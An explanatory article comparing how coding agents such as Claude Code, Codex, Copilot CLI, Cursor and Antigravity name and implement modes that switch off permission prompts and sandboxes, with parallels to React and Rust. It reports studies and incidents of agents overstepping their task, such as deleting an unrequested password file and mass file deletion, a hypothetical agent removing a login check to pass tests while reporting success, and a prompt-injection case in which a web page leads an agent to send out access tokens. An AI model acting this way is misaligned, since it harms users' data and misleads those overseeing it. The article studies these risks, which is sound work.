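# Names for Unsupervised Modes in Coding Agents and What They Tell Users About Risk

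## What is an unsupervised mode, and what can its name tell a user?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming task. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works on it inside the user's own project, sometimes for dozens of steps. Before a step that could do harm, the agent can stop and ask the user whether to proceed, which is called a permission prompt. Many products also have a setting that turns these prompts off. In an unsupervised mode, the agent acts without asking the user first, and no other reviewer takes the user's place.

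Names for unsupervised modes range from "dangerously-skip-permissions" to "YOLO mode" (short for "you only live once") to "allow-all." Users may first see the name in a menu or a colleague's instructions and turn the mode on knowing little else about it. Whether the name helps them depends on what the mode changes, which is easiest to see in a small repair job.

### One failing test, with and without prompts

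Anthropic gives an example of such a job in its developer documentation. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts." The agent runs `npm test`, which runs the project's tests, and gets three failures. It reads the code in auth.ts and its test file, edits auth.ts, and runs the tests again. This time all three pass, and the agent reports in one line that the bug is fixed.

With prompts on, Claude Code reads the two files freely but stops before most edits and commands, so it asks the user before the first test run, before the edit and before the second test run. The prompt for the test run, which Anthropic reproduces in its guide to permissions, shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and up to four answers. The user can say yes, say no, hand the reviewing over to a second model, or say yes and ask not to be prompted again for commands that begin with `npm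 test`. That last answer creates an allow rule, a saved setting that lets one kind of command run without a prompt. The rule covers the second test run and also applies to later sessions in the same project. Saying no ends the turn unless the user adds a comment, which the agent receives as the reason and works from.

To have the agent do the same job unsupervised, the user starts it with a flag, an option typed after a command's name, as in `claude --dangerously-skip-permissions`. Some flags also have an alias, a second and usually shorter name made by the vendor or the user. OpenAI's `--yolo`, for instance, is an alias for `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`. With the flag set, the agent can take the same steps without asking the user anything. The user can still read the record of those steps afterward, but can no longer refuse an action before it happens. GRC's *Claude Code*,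 a guide from a research center at the Illinois Institute of Technology, describes this as losing the natural checkpoint where a user would notice the agent touching the wrong file.

Suppose the agent had made the tests pass by removing a login check. It could still end by reporting that the bug is fixed and all three tests pass. Prompts give the user a chance to see that edit before it happens. Without them, the user has to think to look for it later, which is sometimes good enough. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the program takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, which the user can restore. But restoring a snapshot can't undo changes to a database on another machine or recall a release that has already gone out to customers.

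In a reviewed mode, which falls between constant prompts and none, a second model, not the user, approves or blocks the agent's risky actions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's version allows ordinary edits inside the project without review, and the second model checks most other actions, including shell commands that do more than read. By default, it blocks actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage or running code straight from a download. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. From version 2.1.283 onward, interactive terminal sessions start in this mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise, so asking before every action is no longer the default there.

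A reviewed session and an unsupervised one can look almost identical on screen. In both, the agent fixes the test without asking the user anything. The mode's name matters because it may be the most visible sign of whether anything checked the commands.

### Whether the agent asks, and what it can reach

The second control, besides prompts, is the sandbox, a set of limits the operating system enforces on which files and networks the agent can reach. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* distinguishes permission modes, which determine whether an action runs and whether the user is asked first, from isolation, which restricts what the action can access once it is running. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* makes the same distinction for Codex, where users can set the "approval policy" and "sandbox mode" separately.

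A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can do without judging what the agent is trying to do. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a design in which the operating system blocks commands from writing outside the project folder, except in other locations the user has opened up. Network traffic has to pass through a separate program that blocks addresses the user has not approved. Any program that a command starts inherits the same limits. A command that tries to delete the user's photographs outside those locations fails, whatever led the model to issue it.

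But by default those commands can still read most of the computer, and Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, not the agent's own file-editing tools. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* says the most common mistake is to assume that this sandbox restricts everything.

The two controls can each be on or off, which gives four combinations. The table shows what each combination would mean for the failing test, assuming the sandbox allows changes inside the project folder.

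| | Sandbox on | No sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | The agent fixes the test inside the project folder and asks before going beyond it. (Some setups also ask about steps inside the folder.) | The agent asks before the edit and before each test run. A command the user approves can reach anything the user's account can reach. |
| Agent does not ask | The agent fixes the test inside the project folder. A command that tries to go beyond the limits fails. | The agent fixes the test. Little besides the model's own judgment keeps it inside the project folder. |

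Approval prompts and sandboxing are largely independent controls. OpenAI lets users combine "never ask" with a read-only sandbox, so the agent runs unsupervised but cannot change files, which makes it close to harmless to the local disk. An agent that asks about everything but has no sandbox can do serious damage if the user carelessly approves a single action. A name that indicates only the absence of prompts therefore omits the sandbox, which also determines how much harm a mistake can do. OpenAI's *Sandbox* reserves the phrase "full access" for having neither prompts nor a sandbox. The wording of Anthropic's flag refers only to permissions, and the user has to supply the isolation.

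### What can go wrong

The simplest hazard is a mistaken deletion. In September 2026, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. At more than 400 files a second, a user watching the screen can't react in time and has to stop the command before it starts. Even a prompt before the command may not prevent the mistake, because a user can easily approve a delete command that looks harmless but runs through a junction.

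Agents also do work beyond the request. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 harmless tasks, each with something nearby that the agent had no authority to touch. They tested four products on these tasks in about 7,500 runs. One task was to tidy a folder of five files, two of them trash. Three of the four products also deleted an old-looking file that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Across all the tasks, Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI took out-of-scope actions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and model. OpenHands, an open-source agent that asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 27.7% in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands.

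That gap is too wide to be explained by the model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of asking, since the products differ in other ways as well. The rates also don't show how often agents overstep in everyday work, because Qu and colleagues built the tasks to tempt an agent, and the models date from spring 2026 or earlier. The same applies to *SNARE* (2026), which used another set of purpose-built scenarios and found unauthorized extra actions in 19.51% of them. Both studies show that an agent can overstep on an innocent request with no attacker involved. In Qu and colleagues' tasks about bypassing a safety check, which resemble the imagined login check from earlier, the three permissive products overstepped in roughly a quarter to a third of runs, and OpenHands in about 3%.

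Attackers can also exploit an unsupervised agent. A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a web page can work as a command. The programmer Simon Willison named this attack prompt injection. *Living dangerously with Claude* (Willison, 2025) describes an example from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which a page that seems to ask for help with debugging gets the agent to collect access tokens from the user's machine and send them to an outside address. In the failing-test job, the planted text could be in the documentation of a library the agent consults. Anthropic warns that its unsupervised mode gives no protection against prompt injection.

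A sandbox protects against only some of these hazards. One that blocks connections to unknown addresses would stop the stolen tokens from being sent out, and one that confines writing to the project would protect files elsewhere on the disk. Neither would protect the login check, because the agent needs permission to edit the file that contains it to do its job.

### Where running without prompts makes sense

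The mode has legitimate uses. Programmers often work in containers, which are isolated environments with their own file systems that can be deleted afterward, and in virtual machines, which imitate a separate computer. If the container holds no passwords and only a copy of the code, the worst outcome may be the loss of an afternoon's work. Anthropic tells users to run its unsupervised mode only inside this kind of isolation. If a container prevents Codex's own sandbox from working, OpenAI advises users to turn the sandbox off and rely on the container for isolation.

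Automated jobs are the other ordinary case. Many teams have a server that runs the tests whenever somebody changes the code, and an agent working there has nobody to ask for permission. Claude Code can keep such a job from stalling without giving the agent full freedom. It can refuse every action that would have needed a prompt, so that the agent does only what the team's allow rules and a few built-in exceptions permit. GRC similarly advises people at their desks who find the prompts tedious to try allowing specific safe commands before turning off all the prompts.

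Unsupervised modes are still attractive. Willison started a fresh container, told Claude Code to get an unfamiliar text-recognition model running on awkward hardware, and had breakfast while it worked. The job took 40 minutes and three further instructions. Willison says the agent feels like a completely different product in this mode. He built the talk around two contradictory pieces of advice, always to use the flag and never to use it, and settled on using it in a sandbox. Approval prompts also have a weakness, because people who approve actions all day stop reading them.

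A vendor may recommend a flag in a throwaway container, yet the same flag can be reckless on a laptop that holds the credentials for a company's database. This makes the flag awkward to name, because the user types the same words in both places.

### Four jobs for a name

People expect these names to do several things. One is to describe the function well enough that someone who has read nothing else can predict which questions the agent will stop asking and whether any sandbox stays in place. Another is to convey the risk, so that the reader has a roughly accurate idea of what could happen and how bad it would be. A name that only frightens users doesn't do this, because they may still not know whether to worry about deleted files or stolen passwords.

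A name can also discourage casual use. It succeeds if fewer people turn the mode on where it is unsafe, regardless of what they understand about it. A name that deterred everyone equally would work badly, because it would also deter people who follow the instructions and use a container.

The fourth job is to make the choice easy for others to find. A colleague checking a script, or an administrator checking a whole company's machines, needs to see that somebody has turned the prompts off. A long, unusual name is easy for both people and software to search for. Claude Code's reviewed mode, for instance, blocks the agent by default from launching another agent without human approval or a sandbox, and Anthropic lists `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and `--no-sandbox` as flags that indicate such a launch. There are also other ways to detect or prevent the choice. Codex can log which approval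 and sandbox settings each conversation started with, and Anthropic lets administrators disable its unsupervised mode.

These jobs can conflict. A short alias is easy to type, but a search for "dangerously" will not find `--yolo`. An alarming word may deter people without describing the mode, while an accurate description in calm language may not deter anyone. The following sections assess how well current names do these four jobs.

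## What do coding agents call the mode, and what does each name switch off?

Vendors have no standard name for an unsupervised mode, and most use more than one for their own. The table below gives the names used in five products and the date of the documentation behind each row. The Claude Code row draws on Anthropic's guide to permission modes, the Codex row on OpenAI's *Command line options*, and the row for Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal, on GitHub's command reference. Cursor's *Run Modes* covers the agent in Cursor, a code editor. Google's Antigravity comes as a terminal program and a desktop application. Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* introduces the terminal program, and Agentpedia's *Antigravity Auto Mode & Auto-Accept*, an independent guide, restates Google's settings pages for the desktop application.

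| Product | Name | Other names for the same setting | Permission prompts | Sandbox | Warning beside it | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | `bypassPermissions`; "Bypass permissions" in menus | Off, with a list of exceptions | No change (separate setting) | "Only use this mode in isolated environments" | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Codex | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` | `--yolo` | Off | Off | "Only use inside an externally hardened environment" | OpenAI, May 2026 |
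| Copilot CLI | `--allow-all` | `--yolo`; `/allow-all` and `/yolo` during a session | Off | Limits on folders and web addresses go | None | GitHub, April 2026 |
| Cursor | "Run Everything" | None | Off, unless one of three protections applies | Off | "You accept the risk and want zero prompts" | Cursor, November 2026 |
| Antigravity CLI | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | `always-proceed` in the settings | Off, unless a user's own rule requires one | Separate setting, off by default | "use it with care" | Google, about September 2026 |
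| Antigravity application | "Turbo" | None | Off, unless a user's own rule requires one | Off | "High autonomy, high risk," on the older setting "Always Proceed" | Agentpedia, October 2026 |

Codex's and Cursor's unsupervised modes and Antigravity's Turbo mode all remove the sandbox, but only the long form of Codex's flag includes the word "sandbox". Cursor and Antigravity users have to read a settings page to learn that the sandbox is off.

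GitHub defines `--allow-all` as a combination of three narrower options. The first lets the agent run every tool without confirmation, the second removes the check on which folders it may touch, and the third removes the check on web addresses. A user who types `--allow-all-tools` gets only the first and keeps the other two checks. GitHub's reference is inconsistent about `COPILOT_ALLOW_ALL`, a variable that a script can set in advance. It lists the variable once beside `--allow-all-tools` and once as the equivalent of `--allow-all`.

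The warnings differ too. Anthropic and OpenAI tell users to run the mode only in isolation. Google advises care in its tutorial but doesn't explain what that would involve. GitHub describes `--yolo` in the same neutral tone as the option that turns off color.

Claude Code also runs as an extension inside VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, where the menu calls the mode "Bypass permissions." The table omits Gemini CLI because Google has replaced it with Antigravity CLI. The *Antigravity CLI* page in the documentation for Flutter, Google's app-building toolkit, calls Gemini CLI legacy software, and *Using Google's New AI Command-Line Assistant* (Lin, 2026) gives its retirement date as June 18, 2026. The name "YOLO mode" is still in use. The forum post *Help* offers beginners a way to enable "YOLO mode or similar" in Antigravity CLI, and Lin's full title links the new program's "No-Confirmation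 Mode" to YOLO.

### Four families of names

Hazard names contain a word for danger, as the long flags in Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity CLI do. They are the most informative names in the table. Even without "dangerously", a newcomer could see from "bypass approvals and sandbox" which two controls the Codex flag switches off. But "dangerously" isn't reserved for unsupervised modes. Codex also has `--dangerously-bypass-hook-trust`, which runs hooks (scripts that start automatically at set points in a session) without requiring a saved record that the user trusts them. It doesn't concern permission prompts. An administrator who searches scripts for "dangerously" will find both flags and has to read the rest of each name to tell them apart.

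Some agents use bravado names that make light of the risk. Codex, Copilot CLI and Codeep, a small open-source agent, all have a `--yolo` flag. A user who knows the slang can guess that the mode is reckless, but not what it switches off, which differs between agents. In Codex, `--yolo` removes approvals and the sandbox, while in Copilot CLI it gives the agent access to all tools, folders and web addresses. According to Codeep's *v3.9.0* (2026), the flag turns off confirmations, gives the agent read and write access to the current folder and stops it from asking what a vague request means.

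Automation names, such as "auto," "autopilot" and "turbo," describe how the agent works and leave the user to figure out what it no longer asks about. Among the unsupervised modes in the table, only Google's "Turbo" and, more loosely, `always-proceed` have names of this kind. Elsewhere "auto" usually marks a reviewed mode, as in Claude Code's auto mode and Cursor's Auto-review. Antigravity has both a reviewed and an unsupervised mode among its presets, which are Request Review, Default, Auto (Preview) and Turbo. Auto runs commands in a sandbox and has a separate agent check those that need to leave it, while Turbo has neither protection. A newcomer who saw only the two names could easily take Turbo for a faster version of Auto.

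Copilot CLI's `--autopilot` keeps the agent working with automatic continuation messages, so it doesn't stop and wait for the user to type "go on." GitHub lists it separately from the permission options, and a user can turn on either without the other.

Plain permission names, such as "Run Everything," `--allow-all` and "Bypass permissions," state what the agent may do. Another is "Bypass" in the coding agent Agentforce Vibes. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* lists the agent's other two modes as "Ask every time" and "Run safe defaults."

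"Full access" belongs here too, but its meaning varies. In Codex, `danger-full-access` is a value of the sandbox setting, and a separate flag controls when the agent asks for approval. A user can therefore have "full access" and still get prompts, even though OpenAI elsewhere uses the phrase to mean no prompts and no sandbox.

Antigravity has also had a "Full access" security mode. In *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports still getting prompts. One reply recommends selecting "Full access", setting terminal commands to "Always Proceed" and allowing web addresses on a separate list, which Turbo doesn't cover. But Agentpedia's guide lists web access as allowed under Turbo, so the two sources probably describe different versions.

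### One switch, several names

The same switch can have names from more than one family. OpenAI lists `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` and `--yolo` in one entry with one description, so the switch has both a warning and a joke for a name. Whoever types the command chooses which name other people see. A colleague who finds the long flag in a script can tell that it turns off approvals and the sandbox, but would have to look up `--yolo` to learn that.

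Copilot CLI has both a joke name for the mode, `--yolo`, and a plain one, `--allow-all`. Neither the names nor GitHub's one-line description of the mode contains a warning.

Claude Code uses the word "dangerously" in some places but not others. It appears in the terminal flag, but during the session the status bar reads "bypass permissions on." In the VS Code extension, the user first has to turn on a setting called "Allow dangerously skip permissions." The equivalent setting in Anthropic's desktop application omits the word and reads "Allow bypass permissions mode." When a user approves a plan in a session that started with the mode enabled, the option to proceed reads "Yes, and switch to BYPASS PERMISSIONS (no further prompts) for this session." The capitals make it more conspicuous than the menu label, and the words in parentheses describe the effect more directly than any of the flags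 do.

A user can also run the mode without seeing its name. Claude Code users can follow a session running on their computer from a phone or browser, where a menu normally shows the current mode. The session never sends "Bypass permissions" to that menu, so the menu keeps showing the previous mode after someone switches at the computer.

In addition to the name, Claude Code gives users a warning the first time they start an interactive session with the mode enabled, and asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does without permission checks. The program exits if the user declines. Once the user accepts, it saves the answer and never shows the warning again. On Mac and Linux, Claude Code also refuses to start in this mode as root, the account with unlimited rights over the machine, or through `sudo`, a command that runs a program with those rights. It allows both inside a sandbox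 it recognizes.

### What still asks, and what else goes

Few of these modes switch off every check, though many of their names suggest that they do. Anthropic's guide has the heading "Skip all checks" for Claude Code's mode, and its summary table lists "Everything" as what runs without asking. The same guide also lists actions that Claude Code does not approve automatically in any mode.

Some of these exceptions must be set up. A user can require a prompt every time the agent runs a certain command, an organization can require approval for tools that connect Claude Code to outside services, and another setting makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the project. Other exceptions are built in. Claude Code asks before it deletes a critical location such as the whole disk or the user's home folder. It also lets through tools designed to ask the user a question, and it keeps certain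 checks on messages between sessions. In an automated run, where nobody can answer, it refuses most of these actions.

A user who has changed no settings therefore has few protections left. The deletion check would stop an agent from wiping the home folder but not from emptying a project folder inside it. Nothing on the list would catch the agent removing a login check to make a test pass. By December 2, 2026, Anthropic also offered a way to turn off the prompt for dangerous deletions in this mode.

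The mode also removes safeguards that its name doesn't suggest. In this mode, Claude Code automatically approves writes to a small set of protected files, including its own configuration. No other mode does this, apart from a special case in planning.

That special case is plan mode, in which the agent studies the code and proposes changes without making them. Normally Claude Code enforces this by blocking edits until the user approves the plan. It doesn't block them if the user started the session in a way that makes the unsupervised mode available, even if the user never switches to that mode. For example, the flag `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions` only adds the mode to the menu, but it still removes the block. The model is still instructed not to edit, but if it tries to, the edit goes through without a prompt. A user who reads "plan mode on" in the status bar would reasonably think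 that the program was still blocking edits.

Cursor's "Run Everything" is also an overstatement. A table in Cursor's documentation describes it as a mode for people who want "zero prompts," in which every action runs automatically. But the documentation also lists three protections that can still require approval, covering browser tools, file deletion and changes to files outside the project. A user may therefore see prompts for just the kinds of action that do the most damage. However, Cursor's limits on what the agent may read don't apply in this mode, and Cursor hides the setting for them while the mode is on.

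Rules that forbid an action outright can also survive in an unsupervised mode. In Claude Code, Copilot CLI and Antigravity, a user can ban a particular command, and the ban holds even when the mode is on. Warp, a terminal program with a built-in agent, recommends its "Run until completion" option as a way to bypass the list of banned commands. That option has one of the mildest names, while the two flags called `--dangerously-skip-permissions` both leave such bans in force, so how alarming a name sounds is a poor guide to how much the setting removes.

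Users of early versions of Antigravity complained that its unsupervised mode did less than the name implied. In *Auto execution set to “always proceed” does not behave as expected*, a user who still had to approve most terminal commands called the name misleading and asked Google to rename the option or add "a truly unrestricted YOLO option." In February 2026, another user had both "Turbo" and "Always Proceed" on and still got a prompt for every command. That user's post, *[Feature Request] True YOLO Mode* (2026), cites Claude Code's flag as the model for what Google should build.

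Another forum member traced the fault to missing code and published a patch, so the name may have described what Google intended but the software didn't do. A user can't tell from the name whether the behavior is intended or a fault. Both posters used "YOLO" to mean a mode with no prompts at all, and one of them thought Claude Code's flag was such a mode, although that flag has exceptions too.

### How Codeep got its own flag wrong

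Codeep shows how hard these exceptions are to describe correctly. Its developer introduced `--yolo` on October 2, 2026. According to the release notes, the agent would ask for confirmation only before writing to "files that decide what runs later."

That exception is sensible. Git, which programmers use to track changes to their code, can automatically run small scripts called hooks at certain moments, such as each time somebody saves a set of changes. An agent that can write to a hook can arrange for a command to run after the session has ended, with no agent involved. An agent that can edit the list of outside tools it loads at startup can also arrange for a command to run later.

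But an agent can write a file with the product's file-editing tool or with a shell command. Codeep checked only the first, so under `--yolo` the agent could change a hook with a shell command and the user would never see a prompt. Codeep's *v3.9.2* (2026), released the next morning, corrected the help text to include the fact that shell commands can write those same files. The release notes describe no change to what the flag does.

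The same release also corrected the help text, which had told users that "nothing is saved" from a `--yolo` session. Codeep didn't save the folder access or the confirmation settings, but it saved the conversation as usual.

The incorrect text stood for only about eight hours in a small project, so it can't have misled many people, but even the developer who added the flag got the exception wrong in the help text, the README and the release notes. Claude Code's built-in sandbox has the reverse gap, since it covers only shell commands. In both products, a user told that certain files are protected also needs to know which ways of writing to them the protection covers, and a flag name is unlikely to convey that.

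### What a user who changes products would get wrong

People who switch between agents keep using the names they already know, as the Gemini CLI users who looked for YOLO mode in Antigravity did. Some of their wrong guesses are harmless and others are not, and the word "ask" leads to both kinds.

| Wording | Where it appears | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, and don't ask again" | Claude Code, in a permission prompt | Approves this kind of action from now on (file edits only until the session ends) |
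| `dontAsk` | Claude Code, as a mode | Refuses anything that would have needed a prompt |
| `--ask-for-approval never` | Codex, as a flag | Runs commands without prompts, within whatever sandbox is set |
| `--no-ask-user` | Copilot CLI, as a flag | Stops the agent from asking the user questions; permissions are a separate matter |
| "Never ask" | Warp, under "Ask questions" | Stops the agent from asking the user to clarify the task |

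Claude Code uses "don't ask" in two opposite ways. In the prompt that Anthropic's *Configure permissions* reproduces, "don't ask again" means to go ahead next time without asking, but as the name of a mode, "don't ask" means to refuse without asking. The status bar doesn't clear this up, because it puts the same double arrow before both "don't ask on" and "bypass permissions on."

A Codex user who chose `dontAsk` in Claude Code, thinking it was the unsupervised mode, would lose little, because the agent would refuse to do things and the user would soon notice. The reverse mistake is worse, because someone used to `dontAsk` might set Codex's approvals to "never," expecting it to refuse anything unapproved, and Codex would run those commands. A sandbox, if one is on, would limit the damage. Warp's "Never ask" setting might lead a user to expect no permission prompts, but they would keep appearing.

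"Auto" is more consistent, since in Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity it now means that something other than the user reviews the riskier actions. But the products differ in how they use a sandbox. Antigravity CLI offers its auto mode only when a sandbox is available, Cursor's Auto-review uses one for shell commands when it can, and Claude Code's auto mode doesn't require one. An Antigravity user who sees "auto mode on" in Claude Code might therefore assume that the operating system is confining the agent's commands, when the only safeguard is a second model's judgment.

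"Dangerously" can also mislead users about the sandbox. Suppose a programmer runs Claude Code with its sandbox on and uses `--dangerously-skip-permissions` to get rid of the prompts. The sandbox stays on because it is a separate setting. The programmer then looks for the equivalent flag in Codex. The Codex flag that begins with "dangerously" also removes the sandbox, which is clear from its full name but not from its alias, `--yolo`. The closer match is to set approvals to "never" and leave the sandbox on, and neither of those settings has an alarming name.

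Claude Code and Antigravity CLI have a flag with the same name, but it behaves differently when the agent is planning. Since version 1.3.2, Antigravity CLI's flag has skipped permission prompts but not the step in which the user approves a plan. The user has to turn that step off separately, in a policy that also has a setting called "Always Proceed," according to Google's tutorial for the desktop application. In Claude Code, the flag removes the block on editing during planning. Users who learned in Antigravity that the plan was a safe stopping point can't count on that in Claude Code.

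A Cursor user could make a similar mistake about deletions. With file-deletion protection on, Cursor can ask before it deletes any file, even in "Run Everything." After a few weeks, the user might well conclude that agents always ask before deleting. Claude Code in its unsupervised mode asks only about a few critical locations and would delete files elsewhere without asking.

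## Why do programmers give dangerous options frightening names?

Web programmers were using "dangerously" in names before coding agents existed. React, a library for building web pages, has a property called `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, and its developers have said that they meant the name to frighten people. The programming language Rust uses "unsafe" in a similar way. Programmers have worked with both for years, so there is some evidence of what such words achieve.

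### React's warning and the objection to it

A visitor to a website might post a comment containing HTML, the code that describes a web page, with a hidden instruction to send each reader's login details elsewhere. React normally displays such a comment as plain text, so the instruction doesn't run. With `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, React inserts the comment into the page as HTML, and the instruction can run in every reader's browser. This attack is called cross-site scripting.

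Some sites need the property anyway, for instance to show an article that an editor has formatted with links and italics. They are expected to sanitize the text first by removing any code that could run.

According to React's documentation page *Dangerously Set innerHTML*, the name of the `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` property is "intentionally chosen to be frightening." React's developers wanted safe things to be easy and wanted programmers to state their intent before doing something unsafe. As a further obstacle, the property accepts only text inside a small wrapper, written `{__html: ...}`, so a programmer who carelessly passes in a visitor's username gets nothing on the page. The developers recommend that the function that sanitizes the text also add the wrapper, so that the wrapper marks clean text, but React can't check that the text is clean.

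Some programmers disliked the name `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. In *Feature Request*, a proposal on GitHub, DylanPiercey called the property "gross even though there is great reasoning behind it" and complained that it was long-winded and "not always dangerous." DylanPiercey wanted to replace it with a function, `React.markSafe()`, that would still require programmers to declare that they trusted the HTML. React's developers kept the original name despite this and other proposals, including `bravelySetInnerHTML`.

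DylanPiercey was right that a programmer who has sanitized the text properly is doing nothing dangerous. The frightening name doesn't help a reader tell safe uses from unsafe ones, because it is the same for both. `markSafe`, by contrast, would be just as reassuring when the programmer had wrongly assumed that the text was clean, which is when a reviewer most needs to question the line. A fixed name can't reflect whether the text is clean, because that depends on code elsewhere in the program.

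An operation that sanitizes its own input doesn't need a frightening name. *Keep calm and don't use dangerouslySetInnerHTML anymore* introduces a React library whose `safelySetInnerHTML` filters the HTML and by default allows only a few kinds of formatting. Browsers now have their own sanitizing function, plainly named `setHTML()`. According to Braun, in *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()*, programmers can substitute it for the older method and get the same result without the cross-site scripting. The equivalent for a coding agent would be a single option that turns off the prompts and puts the agent in a sandbox.

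### "Unsafe" in Rust

The programming language Rust has an alarming keyword, `unsafe`. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, rejects code that might misuse memory, for example by reading data the program has already discarded. But it also rejects some correct code because it can't prove the code correct, and it can't check libraries written in other languages, such as C. To write such code or call such a library, a programmer has to use a block marked `unsafe`.

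Programmers can't use Rust's unsafe operations by accident, because the compiler rejects them without the `unsafe` keyword. The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* points out that the keyword allows only a short list of extra operations, and that Rust's other checks still apply inside an `unsafe` block.

Even people who use Rust's `unsafe` keyword can recognize it as a warning without understanding what it does. *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust for Interoperation* (McCormack, Dougan and colleagues, 2025) cites another group's interviews with 26 Rust developers, ten of whom thought that an unsafe block turned off Rust's safety restrictions entirely.

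McCormack and colleagues also asked programmers how they deal with unsafe code. They interviewed 19 people who regularly wrote it, then used the interviews to design a survey, which they advertised in Rust forums and a newsletter in September 2023. Of 368 responses, they kept the 160 that were complete, passed fraud checks and came from people with at least a year of Rust experience and some contact with unsafe code.

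Of the 160, 82% said they "always" or "most of the time" avoid an unsafe interface when a safe alternative exists, and 10% said they "sometimes" or "never" do. An interface is a set of functions that a library offers to other programs. 77% had written unsafe code because they knew of no safe alternative, 47% because the unsafe version was faster or used less memory, and 18% because it was easier.

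These answers are consistent with the word deterring people, but they don't isolate its effect. Rust programmers also have a good technical reason to prefer a safe interface, because the compiler then checks their work. The answers are self-reports from a community that, according to the interviewees, strongly prefers safety, so some respondents may have described what they think a good Rust programmer does rather than what they do themselves.

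### How much unsafe code programmers publish

The survey can be checked against published code. Rust programmers share their work in packages called crates, and several groups have counted how many contain the keyword.

The most careful of these counts is in *How Do Programmers Use Unsafe Rust?* (2020), by Astrauskas, Matheja and colleagues, who tried to compile every package in Rust's central repository and excluded the 15.8% that failed. In 92.3% of the packages they analyzed, at most a tenth of the code was unsafe. But among packages with any unsafe statements, about a quarter had at least 20% unsafe code, and the researchers concluded that they "cannot claim that developers use unsafe Rust sparingly." *Is unsafe an Achilles' Heel?* (2023) repeated the count by searching the source text without compiling it. The Rust Foundation published a newer count in 2024.

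| Date of the code | Count by | Crates counted | Crates with unsafe code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Astrauskas and colleagues | 31,867 | 7,507 | 23.6% |
| January 2023 | *Is unsafe an Achilles' Heel?* | 103,516 | 21,506 | 20.8% |
| May 2024 | Rust Foundation | about 127,000 | 24,362 | 19.1% |

An earlier study cited by Astrauskas and colleagues put the share at 29% in September 2018. It has fallen since then, although the number of crates with unsafe code has more than tripled. Astrauskas and colleagues suggest that the early part of the decline happened because many of the newer crates are ordinary applications that don't need unsafe code, and because Rust's security working group had been campaigning to reduce it. The three counts used different methods, so the later, smaller differences may not mean much.

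The counts don't contradict the survey, which was about what people do when a safe alternative exists. According to the Rust Foundation, most unsafe code calls libraries written in other languages, and those calls often have no safe alternative. But neither the counts nor the survey can show what would have happened if Rust's designers had picked a calmer word, such as "unchecked." Experiments on warnings are better suited to that question because they vary the word and keep everything else the same.

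### A word that software can find

A distinctive name is useful even if it frightens nobody. React's *Design Principles* explains that in a codebase as large as Facebook's, with more than 50,000 components, programmers need to be able to search for every use of a feature. React's developers therefore gave long, unusual names to features they wanted people to notice, including the harmless `componentDidMount`. They describe `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` as "hard to miss in a code review," in which a colleague reads a change before it becomes part of the product.

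Software can search for the word too. Biome, a program that checks code for likely mistakes, reports every use of `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` as an error by default. Biome's *noDangerouslySetInnerHtml (JavaScript)* lists three equivalent rules from other tools. These checks match only the name. React Doctor's *react-doctor/no-danger*, a guide to one such rule, warns that the rule can't detect whether a sanitizer has already cleaned the text, so it also flags clean text, and someone has to review each case and dismiss the false alarms. This partly answers DylanPiercey's complaint, because a team that uses the name this way takes it as a sign that a line needs checking, without assuming the line is faulty.

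Rust projects can also ban the unsafe keyword from parts of a program, as the developers of the operating system Tock have done. *Tock* (2026) reports that the system's core grew significantly over a decade while its use of unsafe blocks held steady. Where the developers allowed the keyword, they often found new uses for it. The ban therefore probably explains some of the restraint, although the parts that allow unsafe code are also the ones that need it.

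Searching a program's own code for the word "unsafe" won't find unsafe code in the libraries it calls, and *Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* (2025) notes that the programmer may not know it is there. *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?* (2020) found that fewer than 30% of Rust libraries use the keyword themselves, but that the compiler can't fully check more than half of them because of unsafe code in the libraries they rely on.

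Even where a search would work, people may not run one. In the survey by McCormack and colleagues, 88% of respondents sometimes or never checked the libraries they relied on for unsafe code. About 18 of the 160 had ever used `cargo-geiger`, a tool that counts unsafe code.

The number of times a word appears is also a poor measure of risk. *Crustify* (2026) compares two Rust libraries, one of which allows only one unsafe operation per unsafe block. That library looks worse by keyword count, with about twice as many unsafe blocks and, according to `cargo-geiger`, 93% more unsafe expressions. But its unsafe blocks cover 17% fewer lines, and none contains more than one unsafe operation, while the other library has 400 blocks that do.

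### The same word on the command line

Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and Codex's `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` resemble React's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. In what appears to be a copy of Codex's source code, the description of the Codex flag includes the words "EXTREMELY DANGEROUS" and describes it as intended only for environments that have their own sandbox. A change titled *feat* adds the alias "yolo" in one line just below that description.

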